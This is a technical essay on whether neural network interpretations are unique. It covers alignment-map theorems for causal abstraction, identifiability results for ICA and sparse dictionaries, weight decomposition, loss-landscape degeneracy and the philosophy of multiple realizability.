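### A theorem about free maps

Sutter and colleagues proved that this can be done for nearly any network, under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text and digital images. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations from which the rest of the network would produce that output. The network must be big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must solve the task. Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the same task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map,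 and every permitted swap has the predicted result.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that produces the same outputs as the network, so the theorem does not imply that a network trained to add can be read as playing chess.

The proof is easiest to follow with exclusive-or. Suppose a network computes it with a hidden layer of two neurons, and the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 land on four different points in that layer. Suppose also that the chosen algorithm for exclusive-or has a variable v, say "a without b", which is 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0. The map φ sends the four points, in order, to the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first number stands for v, and a key gives the value of v for each number. For example, 3 means the input was 10, so v is 1. The second number is a spare copy of the first.

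Swapping v from the source 10 into the base 00 gives the pair (3, 1). No input produces that pair, so the researcher can choose where the inverse of φ sends it. The algorithm's output for this swap is 1, so the researcher sends (3, 1) to any unused point in the activation space from which the rest of the network outputs 1. The same method works for all twelve mixed pairs. The general proof applies it layer by layer. Unused points always remain, because there are only countably many inputs and swaps but uncountably many real numbers.

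If the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's states can be arbitrarily complex, it can store the algorithm's state for each input. The network then only has to give each input a different activation vector and be able to produce each output.

The sum network described earlier violates the assumption that different inputs keep different activations. The inputs 01 and 10 give identical hidden activations, so no map of that layer, however complicated, can make an algorithm with the variable "a without b" fit. A layer that discards information therefore rules out ontologies that depend on that information.

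Large language models may discard very little information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability one, if it computes with unlimited precision. Simpler networks can lose information, since max(0, x) treats all negative numbers alike, but they found no two inputs with the same activations in the simpler networks they tested. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in principle, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to make every word in its vocabulary the most likely one, though earlier work suggests that this rarely matters.

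### Perfect scores for untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged and assigns variables directly to neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

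They first used the task with two pairs, where each item was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and got over 99% of answers right. They tested one algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them, and another that computes only the left equality and then works out the answer in a single step. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy for both algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which researchers would normally take to mean that the variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map.

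They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the best of five runs, the most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy on the algorithm with both equalities, where guessing would give about 50%.

A third algorithm first copies the whole first item and then computes the answer. All three kinds of map stayed at around 50%, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists and the activations seem to contain the first item. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small to learn the perfect map. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign that the required maps are contorted, and say that reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for this algorithm, but the same networks learned almost perfect maps for the other two algorithms.

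Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name. They made the swaps in the middle layer.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, could do the task, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all the models, including the two that failed. For models with random weights, the alignment was 100% accurate at every size. For the small models, it was less accurate after training than before, perhaps because training confined their activations to fewer directions and made the information harder to extract.

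A model that cannot do a task can still pass the test for implementing an algorithm for it, because the map can do the task itself and use the rest of the model to output the result, as with the copying circuit. The map is trained on the algorithm's answer for each swap. The test scores only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map determines which activations the later layers receive. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

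Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from step zero onward, while one- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect scores only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

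### Allowing only linear maps

One reply is to restrict φ to linear functions, as most researchers already do. A rotation of a layer with 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers however many inputs there are, so it cannot store the answers for a large set of inputs.

This rule also gives the intuitive result that the copying circuit does not run the pairwise algorithm under linear maps. With a linear map, the value of D₂ after a swap would be a sum of two terms, one that depends only on the source and one that depends only on the base. The pairwise algorithm requires this sum to be above a threshold exactly when two bits match, which no sum of that form can do.

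The rule has some basis in how networks work. Neurons take weighted sums of their inputs, so a later neuron can pick out linearly encoded information in one step. Geiger and colleagues describe linear decodability as a decent heuristic for what the rest of a system can easily use. It is only a heuristic, because the several layers after a middle layer can together extract information that one weighted sum cannot.

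Networks do sometimes encode information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. In some of them, the direction of a vector stood for the symbol and its size for the position in the list. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts in large language models are non-linear, while Geiger and colleagues say there is no known case of a pretrained language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable. Some of this disagreement is over what counts as non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle rather than a line, but a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

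Whether a linear map fits depends on the network, but the analyst's choice to consider only linear maps affects what the results can show. A researcher who tests only linear maps cannot cite their success as evidence that the network encodes everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise using this restriction when there is independent reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Even then, a linear map can learn some of the task itself. In their language model experiment, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

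### Counting the cost of the map

Researchers could instead allow any map but penalise its complexity. The same issue came up earlier with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the property itself and reveal little about the network. Researchers responded by checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, by plotting accuracy against complexity, or by measuring how short a description of the labels the probe allowed. Sutter and colleagues say that the field never settled on an answer.

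Their own results suggest that the plot is worth making. With an eight-layer map, the indirect object algorithm can be found even in an untrained model with 410 million parameters, but with one- or two-layer maps it can be found only once training is well under way. Because the family of maps is held fixed, this difference reflects a change in the network rather than what a researcher hoped to find. It seems reasonable to interpret it as the model taking over computation that the map had to do before. Comparing each score with that of the same kind of map on a random network would be an easy safeguard, since a perfect score means little if a random network reaches it too.

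However, the plot does not determine which algorithm to choose. Suppose one algorithm reaches 90% accuracy with a rotation and a rival reaches 99% with a two-layer map. Choosing between them requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies added layers, and the network does not determine that. The measure of complexity is also a choice. Counting the layers of a reversible network makes some functions simple and others complex, and a different family of maps could reverse the order. The larger question of whether simplicity is a sign that a pattern is real comes up again with Dennett.

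### Demanding that the map work on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that, in a minimal sense, these networks do implement all those algorithms. Someone with the right map could control the network through the algorithm's variables, changing one without disturbing the rest. But most such maps are poor explanations, because people who ask how a system works usually want to know what it will do next. They have seen only a sample of its behaviour, they may want to predict the effects of further training, and the task itself may be open-ended.

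They give the example of a child who can do the task with two pairs when the items are shapes and faces. The hypothesis is that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements. If that is right, and the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed with shapes and arrows straight away. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to mean "same" meant at most "same face". They also report a similar result for language models from Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would behave on variations of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira rather than Canadian dollars.

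Sutter and colleagues checked free maps against this standard in only one experiment, on indirect object identification, and the maps did badly. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. The maps did carry over to new sentences that reused the familiar names, so testing only on such sentences would have hidden the failure. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples so closely that nothing carries over to others.

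Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts a system as memorising if its description has to grow with the number of answers it gives, and as knowing a subject if a description of fixed size covers an unlimited number of them. This criterion fits the contrast between alignment maps, since a rotation has a fixed size, while the map built in the proof needs a new entry for every new input and swap. Choi adds that the measure is always relative to a chosen domain and level of description.

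The same is true of the demand for generalisation. Analysts decide whether a map has to work for new names, new languages or nonsense, and whether it meets that requirement then depends on the network. Geiger and colleagues hope for more, since they think the maps that generalise will be those whose parts are "native" to how the system works. But they do not define "native" independently of prediction, and they expect the right restrictions to vary between kinds of system and task.

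A preference among maps is hard to avoid, because without one a network can never be wrong. Suppose a network follows the pairwise algorithm except on one pair of different faces, where it enters the state it normally has for matching faces and gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that it has misrepresented the faces as the same, but a modified algorithm with the variable "the same, or this one odd pair" fits the network perfectly, with no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues point out that an analyst who calls the answer an error has to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse.

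Even the pairwise circuit and the copying circuit can lead to different predictions. They would not differ on arrows, since both circuits handle arrows correctly if each one enters as a 0 or a 1, but they might differ on further learning. Suppose the rule changes so that the second pair counts as matching only when both bits are 1. The pairwise circuit needs to change its response to one of the four combinations of A₃ and A₄. If it learns the new rule from examples with one first pair, it will apply it to every other first pair. In the copying circuit, the component D₂ has sixteen combinations of inputs, and its response to four of them has to change. If it learns them one at a time, it will keep giving its old response, which is now wrong, on first pairs it has not yet seen.

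## Which added assumptions make a decomposition unique?

Allowing only linear alignment maps leaves far fewer rival interpretations of a network than allowing any map. This restriction is an added assumption, and statisticians have proved theorems about which assumptions leave a single answer and how much ambiguity remains.

A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always produce different distributions of data. Suppose a scale can only weigh two boxes together. Ten thousand weighings would give us their total weight very precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much each box weighs, so the total is identifiable and the separate weights are not. If we assume the boxes weigh the same, both weights become identifiable, but no weighing on that scale can check the assumption.

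In most of the theorems below, an unknown function g maps hidden sources s to observations x = g(s). The question is whether x alone determines s. For a network, x would be a layer's activations and s its features.

### A round cloud and a square one

Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, that each follow a standard Gaussian (bell curve) distribution, and mix them by a rotation of 45 degrees:

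x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The probability density of the pair (s₁, s₂) is exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so (x₁, x₂) has the same distribution as (s₁, s₂). Someone who sees only x cannot tell whether the sources were rotated by 45 degrees, 10 degrees or not at all, however many points they collect.

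Now let each source be uniform between −1 and 1. The pairs (s₁, s₂) fill a square, and after the same rotation they fill a diamond with its corners on the axes. The diamond's edges show the directions of the original axes. x₁ and x₂ are still uncorrelated, so a method that uses only correlations cannot recover the rotation, but they are no longer independent. When x₁ is close to its maximum of √2, x₂ has to be close to 0.

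An algorithm can find the axes by searching for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. For the square, it is −1.2 along the original axes and −0.6 along the diagonals. For the round cloud, it is 0 in every direction.

Some ambiguity remains even for the square. It looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection, so we cannot tell from the data which source was s₁ or whether its sign was reversed. If the sources' ranges are unknown, doubling a source's range and halving its mixing weights also gives the same data. The sources are therefore identifiable up to order, sign and scale, which is roughly the "unique up to relabelling" that a single ontology requires.

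### Independence is enough only if the mixing is linear

Independent component analysis (ICA) generalises the example. It assumes that x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the components of s, called sources, are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one source is Gaussian, x determines A and s up to the order, sign and scale of the sources.

The result depends heavily on linearity. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if g can be any smooth invertible function, there are always infinitely many sets of independent sources that explain the data. For example, an adult's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height are independent, and together they determine height and weight. The same is true of the adult's weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight. The two pairs consist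 of different variables, but both fit the data equally well.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues brought this problem to machine learning in 2019. Researchers were then training autoencoders on unlabelled images, hoping that each coordinate of the code would capture one factor, such as an object's shape or colour. They called this disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues proved that it is impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data. Given two or more independent factors, one can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. The new variables have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all the factors. This works for uniform sources too, so even the square's axes cannot be recovered once non-linear mixing is possible. The team also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the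 training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

Joshi and colleagues group the ways to make a decomposition unique into three kinds. Researchers can use data from interventions, such as pairs of samples from before and after a change. They can use natural variation, such as sources whose statistics shift over time or between contexts. Or they can restrict the candidate solutions, as linear ICA does.

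Sparse shift autoencoders, which some of the same researchers developed, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. A theorem guarantees that they recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. However, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method will not separate them, even if the network uses them differently. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that cannot be told apart without a magnet.

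### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse autoencoders assume sparsity instead of independence. In matrix form, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z has at most m nonzero entries.

Suppose first that D is known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that z is unique if the "spark" of D is greater than 2m. The spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If z and z′ both give x, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2m non-zero entries. If it were not zero, some set of at most 2m columns would be dependent, and the spark could not be greater than 2m.

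For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane have spark 3, because any two are independent but all three together are not. If each data point uses one direction, the code is unique. If a data point can use two, the point (2, 1) can be written as 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) or as 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), and these codes are equally sparse.

The dictionary itself is normally unknown too. In the example with one direction per point, the data lie on three lines through the origin, and the directions of those lines give the dictionary. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved a general version in 2015. With enough sufficiently sparse data and no noise, a dictionary that gives different sparse codes different outputs is unique up to the order and scale of its columns.

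Researchers have since adapted such theorems to sparse autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable even when their number is unknown and exceeds the layer's dimension. It assumes, among other things, that each data point contains no more than a fixed number of features, and it identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that sparse autoencoders recover extremely sparse features, provided that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. This last condition is severe because a 500-dimensional space has room for at most 1,000 such directions, and researchers routinely train dictionaries many times larger than the layer.

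It is hard to check whether real dictionaries meet the conditions because no efficient method is known for computing the spark of a large dictionary. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as the greatest similarity between any two columns. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn meet such conditions. It also says that the encoder, which is close to a single linear step, is probably too simple to compute the usual sparse codes even if D were known. An autoencoder could therefore miss a unique decomposition even when one exists.

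### Models that make the same predictions

Another theorem, by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues (2021), needs neither sparsity nor independence, but it leaves more ambiguity. It covers models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), give each possible output y a vector g(y), and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The last layer of a language model has this form. The difference between the log-probabilities of two outputs y and y₀ is then

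f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If another model of the same width, with vectors f′ and g′, makes exactly the same predictions, then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every x and y. Suppose the vectors have length d, and for some d outputs the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent in both models. Solving the equations for these d outputs gives f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A.

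The two models' representations are therefore the same up to an invertible linear map. If a flat boundary separates positive from negative sentences in one model, some flat boundary does so in the other. But the map need not preserve angles, so two concepts at right angles in one model may be nearly parallel in the other. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this degree of uniqueness is enough to classify inputs, but that editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual components.

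Sparsity could remove much of the remaining ambiguity. If f′(x) = Dz, then f(x) = (AD)z, so a sparse code for one model is also a sparse code for the other, with a different dictionary. Because A is invertible, AD has the same spark as D. So if the activations are sparse enough, both models have the same features up to order and scale. But the theorem covers only the layer that feeds the output, and it requires the two models to make identical predictions, which separately trained models almost never do.

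### Eigenvalues instead of features

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for something in a network that is unique up to order. They treat a transformer's layers as steps in time. The vector at one word position changes from layer to layer, partly because of what attention brings in from other words, which they treat as an outside input u.

The change from one layer to the next is non-linear, but it may look linear through the right measurements. If each layer squared a positive number x, for example, log x would double at every layer. Dhor and Chen choose a list of measurements Ψ(x) and look for matrices A and B such that

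Ψ(next layer) = AΨ(x) + Bu.

They then compute the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which A scales its eigenvectors. A pattern grows from one layer to the next if its eigenvalue is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Eigenvalues do not depend on how the measurements are combined. Suppose A doubles one measurement and halves another, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5. A researcher who instead records the sum and difference of the two measurements gets the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), which has the same eigenvalues.

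The theorem makes three assumptions. The list of measurements must be closed, meaning that the next layer's measurements are linear combinations of the current ones. The outside inputs must vary in every direction. The eigenvalues must be distinct, though Dhor and Chen get a weaker bound without this assumption. The eigenvalues are then identifiable up to order, with an error proportional to 1/√M for M samples.

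The decomposition is unique only relative to the space of functions that the measurements span. Two researchers with different closed lists of measurements would each find true eigenvalues of the underlying process, but not necessarily the same ones. Real lists are only approximately closed, and more data does not remove the resulting error. Treating attention as an outside input is also a choice. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of attention that the current state could predict, the eigenvalues moved 5 to 9 times as much as they differed between two halves of the data.

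The experiments partly support the theorem. Estimates from separate halves of the data converged in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Only Qwen reached the predicted rate, and only for the largest error among the eigenvalues; the median error shrank more slowly. Some evidence suggests the eigenvalues are not just a product of the method. When Dhor and Chen added the length of the activation vector to the measurements, the largest eigenvalue came close to the rate at which that length grows per layer (1.137 against 1.111 in GPT-2 small).

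Dhor and Chen tried to find the mechanism for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using modes, their name for the directions that match the eigenvalues. Removing the eight most relevant modes cut the model's preference for the correct name by 25%, while removing eight principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, cut it by 60%. The 16 most relevant modes also varied between data samples, with a median agreement of only 0.29. Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable object and the legible object are different.

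They also claim to show that the variation between sparse autoencoders is structural, because the training objective does not require closure. But they prove only that sparse dictionaries need not meet the conditions of their theorem, and a dictionary could still be unique for another reason, such as sparsity. Lack of closure also does not seem to explain the variation. When they added a penalty that pushes a sparse autoencoder towards closure, the eigenvalues became 41% more stable, but the average similarity between the features of different training runs fell from 0.53 to 0.43.

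### The shortest description

Another proposal is to choose the shortest decomposition that describes the network accurately. The minimum description length principle measures a hypothesis by the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its errors. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) adapts this principle to networks. Whoever wants the explanation sets a limit on error, and the best explanation is the shortest one within that limit.

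Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into a representation cost and an interpretation cost. The representation cost covers the parts and the wiring between them, and does not depend on the reader. The interpretation cost covers relating the parts to human concepts, and varies with the reader. Splitting a part into simpler ones improves an explanation only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises. They call this the parsimony criterion.

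Even the representation cost depends on a choice of code. Suppose it is the number of logic gates in a description, and compare two descriptions of exclusive-or. With AND, OR and NOT gates, "a or b, and not both" is shorter, taking four gates, while "a without b, or b without a" takes five. With OR and a single gate for "p without q", the second description is shorter. It takes three gates, while the first still takes four because "both" has to become "a without (a without b)".

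The choice of code does not matter for the sum network described earlier, because any description that uses "a without b" is inaccurate about its hidden layer, whatever the code. It does matter for networks whose activations fit both descriptions. By a classic theorem, switching between general-purpose codes changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily exceed the difference in length between two rival decompositions.

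Gauderis and colleagues accept that the code expresses a prior belief. They recommend a code that gives short descriptions to structures people expect to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression improves the explanation whenever the code ranks descriptions in the same order as their difficulty for the reader. The proof therefore assumes that shorter descriptions are easier to understand, which one would have liked compression to ensure.

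### Decomposing the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes one of two methods that apply a similar idea to the weights instead of the activations. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of component vectors. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is simple, meaning it involves few directions and layers.

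They give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that one component could hold all of that knowledge, even though it may be spread over many neurons and layers. Removing the component should then matter only for inputs that use the fact.

Requiring the components to add up to the weights leaves the same freedom as in the rotation example. If a layer's weight matrix leaves its two inputs unchanged, for example, the matrix is exactly the sum of a part that passes on the first input and a part that passes on the second. It is also exactly the sum of a part that projects the inputs onto one diagonal and a part that projects them onto the other.

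The inputs can determine which decomposition needs fewer parts. If only one input is ever active at a time, the first decomposition needs one part per example and the diagonal one needs two. If the data are spread equally in all directions, both almost always need two parts, so neither is preferred. The weights are the same in each case, so the preferred decomposition depends on the inputs as well as the network.

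Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. The method recovered the expected mechanisms with small errors. This confirms that it finds sparse, simple mechanisms where they exist, but it doesn't show that language models have such mechanisms.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply a later version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many small pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They also train a function to estimate which pieces matter for a given input.

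The main change is to the test, which checks that the pieces said not to matter can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. An earlier version removed random combinations, whereas the new one searches for the combination that does the most damage. This search can expose two supposedly idle pieces that cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing one breaks the output. The circuit tests discussed earlier could miss such a pair because they disable everything outside the circuit at once.

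Bushnaq and colleagues report that their pieces are about as interpretable as those of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. For a given number of active pieces, their decomposition reconstructs the model's behaviour better than transcoders do, and its pieces split into finer versions less often. Some pieces in the attention layers span several heads. Two of these pieces together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be", and another pair has a largely overlapping role, so the decomposition still contains redundancy.

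The method assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that if this were false for some network, that network could not be divided into separate working parts. They call components that pass all their tests strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but note in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

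### Is the assumption true of the network?

Every method above gets uniqueness, or something close to it, from an assumption, and a different assumption gives a different answer. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of the pragmatists, because an assumption can be a claim about the network that is true or false even if it is hard to check. For example, if we know only the total weight of several boxes, we can work out the weight of each by assuming they all weigh the same, and that assumption is either true or false.

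An added assumption can also define what a researcher wants to find. Joshi and colleagues point out that ICA can be defined as a search for the most independent directions in the data, without assuming hidden sources. Under that definition, a unique answer reveals little about the network. For example, principal components are unique whenever their variances differ, but they are always at right angles, even if the data come from two sources whose directions are 60 degrees apart.

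If the assumption is a claim, it should be testable. After fitting linear ICA, one can check whether the components are independent, since no linear map will make them so for most non-linear mixtures. For a sparse dictionary, one can generate random data with the same mean and correlations as the activations and train a second dictionary on them. If the second dictionary is just as sparse and accurate, the first gives no evidence of sparse features. Readable labels are not enough, because automatic scores for how well a label describes a feature can be high even for random structure, as Joshi and colleagues note.

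Passing these checks would show that the assumption is true of the activations, but not that it is true of the computation. Suppose a layer holds two independent uniform sources, s₁ and s₂, and the rest of the network uses only their sum. ICA correctly recovers s₁ and s₂, uniquely up to order, sign and scale. But changing s₁ has no effect on the output if s₂ changes by the opposite amount. Interventions can reveal that the network uses only the sum, which no theorem about the distribution of activations could do.

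Joshi and colleagues propose first asking an easier question, whether different methods agree. Agreement between methods that make different assumptions would be good evidence, because an artefact of one assumption should not appear under another, but two methods that both reward sparsity could agree for that reason alone. Disagreement is also informative, but it does not show which method is wrong. The modes and principal components in GPT-2 small disagreed, which Dhor and Chen explain by noting that principal components describe what one layer holds, while modes describe what passes between layers. In their tests, the advantage of principal components at predicting later layers almost disappeared over about eight layers.

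Weight decomposition comes closest to testing its own assumption, because its adversarial search intervenes on the network and a decomposition can fail that test. If each input needs only a few pieces even under the worst removals, the network is modular on those inputs, to within the error allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. The training objective did not reward editability, so the successful edit is some evidence that the pieces correspond to something the model uses. It counts against a rival decomposition only if the rival predicts a different result for the same edit.

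## Does it matter that many different networks solve the same task?

Even a decomposition that passes every test describes only the network it came from. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting weights usually produces two networks that behave almost alike but have very different weights. "Different networks do the same thing" can mean several things, as the exclusive-or networks illustrate, so the difference in weights doesn't by itself show that a network's concepts are arbitrary.

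| what varies | what stays the same | example |
|---|---|---|
| weights | the function | double the weights into one neuron of the sum network and halve the weight out of it |
| structure | the algorithm | one network holds "a or b" in a single neuron, another spreads it over ten |
| algorithm | the behaviour | the sum network and the difference network agree on all four ordinary inputs |
| mechanisms inside one network | the network | a network contains both pairs of neurons and averages their results |

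Only the last row, redundancy, is about a single network. The other rows compare networks, so using them to support a claim about any one network's ontology requires a further argument.

### Many weights, one function

Each neuron in the exclusive-or networks applies max(0, x) to its weighted sum. Such a neuron is called a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. If a ReLU has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, an input of 1 contributes max(0, 2) × 3 = 6 to the next layer, and an input of −1 contributes 0. A ReLU with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1.5 contributes max(0, 4) × 1.5 = 6 and 0 for the same inputs, so the two are interchangeable. In general, multiplying the incoming weight by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the ReLU's contribution unchanged.

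Reordering a layer's hidden neurons, along with their weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged. Three hidden neurons can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and ten in 3,628,800.

Neither symmetry is a reason to doubt that a network has one ontology, since rescaling a neuron is like switching from metres to feet. But rescaling can mislead a researcher who ranks neurons by activation size. The neuron with 4 in and 1.5 out has activations twice as large as its twin's, so the researcher could call the same neuron important in one network and minor in the other. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives rescaling as a reason to distrust methods that rely on the absolute size of individual weights.

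### Flat directions in the loss landscape

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. If each setting of the weights is a location and its loss is the height of the ground there, the rescaling symmetry gives the low ground long flat lines instead of single lowest points. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three further sources of flatness, which depend on what the network has learned.

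The simplest case occurs when neurons carry overlapping information. If two neurons always have the same activation f on the data, a later neuron that receives them with weights 1 and 3 gets an input of 4f. Weights of 2 and 2, or 10 and −6, give the same result. Only the sum matters, so for each neuron in the next layer, one of the two weights can take any value if the other compensates. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which favours 2 and 2 because that pair has the smallest sum of squares.

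Flatness also arises when some difference between neurons has no effect on later layers, for example because those layers use only the sum of two neurons' activations.

The third source is neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. Suppose one neuron counts the apples in a picture and another counts the pears, and every picture has at least one of each, so both neurons are always on. If the next layer has to compute twice the apples plus three times the pears, it can use weights 2 and 3. But the second neuron could instead count apples and pears together, with weights −1 and 3 in the next layer. For two apples and five pears, both networks give 19.

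This change does more than relabel or rescale neurons. One network has a neuron for pears and the other has a neuron for fruit, although they compute the same function. Researchers who match variables to single neurons would give the two networks different ontologies, but with a linear alignment map they would find pears, apples and total fruit in both. So whether this kind of flatness changes the ontology depends on which maps are allowed, as discussed earlier.

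Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how flat the loss is around its minimum. It uses the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. If this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss (w − 3)², these settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If a second weight adds a loss term of the same form, the settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 again, as if there were one weight. Bushnaq and Mendel's team therefore uses 2λ as an effective parameter count.

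The count depends on the tolerance. For a loss of c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c, λ is 1/4 at coarse tolerances, where the fourth-power term dominates, and 1/2 at fine tolerances, where the squared term dominates. Choosing the tolerance is an open problem, and they advise basing it on the question being studied, for example by using the variation between training runs. They also measure the loss against the original network's outputs instead of the correct answers, because two networks with equal scores may make different mistakes.

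Braun and colleagues point out that the learning coefficient measures degeneracy over all the data, whereas their weight decomposition is meant to find directions that are free on some inputs but not others.

One proposal is to describe networks in a way that ignores these freedoms, and Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues show that such a description can have fewer interactions between its parts. It would be a better candidate for a network's ontology than the raw neurons. But it can't treat all weights that give the same outputs on the data as equivalent, because it would then describe the sum network and the difference network identically and capture only their behaviour.

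### One algorithm, many structures

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used multiple realizability to argue that mental states are not identical to brain states. He reasoned that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can presumably all feel pain, but their brains are unlikely to be in the same physical and chemical state when they do. He proposed that pain is defined by its function, much as a program is defined by what it does and not by the machine that runs it.

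Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Economists have useful generalisations about money, but payments can involve coins, shells or signatures on cheques, which have no interesting physical property in common. A physicist could list every physical form of payment without capturing any of those generalisations.

Later philosophers raised several objections:

- William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that Putnam had described brains too finely and minds too coarsely. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function and do so across species, so animals that share a mental state may share a brain state too.
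- Lawrence Shapiro asked in 2000 which physical differences should count. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one hardly realise "corkscrew" in different ways, whereas one that works by levers and one that works by simple pulling do. But if the mechanisms differ that much, there may be little to say about corkscrews in general beyond the fact that they remove corks.
- Jaegwon Kim compared such kinds to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Tests on samples of one mineral tell us little about the other, so there may be no laws about jade as such.

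Shapiro's and Kim's points apply to neural networks. Replacing the sum network with the difference network changes how the answer is produced, but rescaling a ReLU doesn't, just as a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks the same way. If "networks that compute exclusive-or" is a kind like jade, which covers two different minerals, an explanation of one such network may not hold for another.

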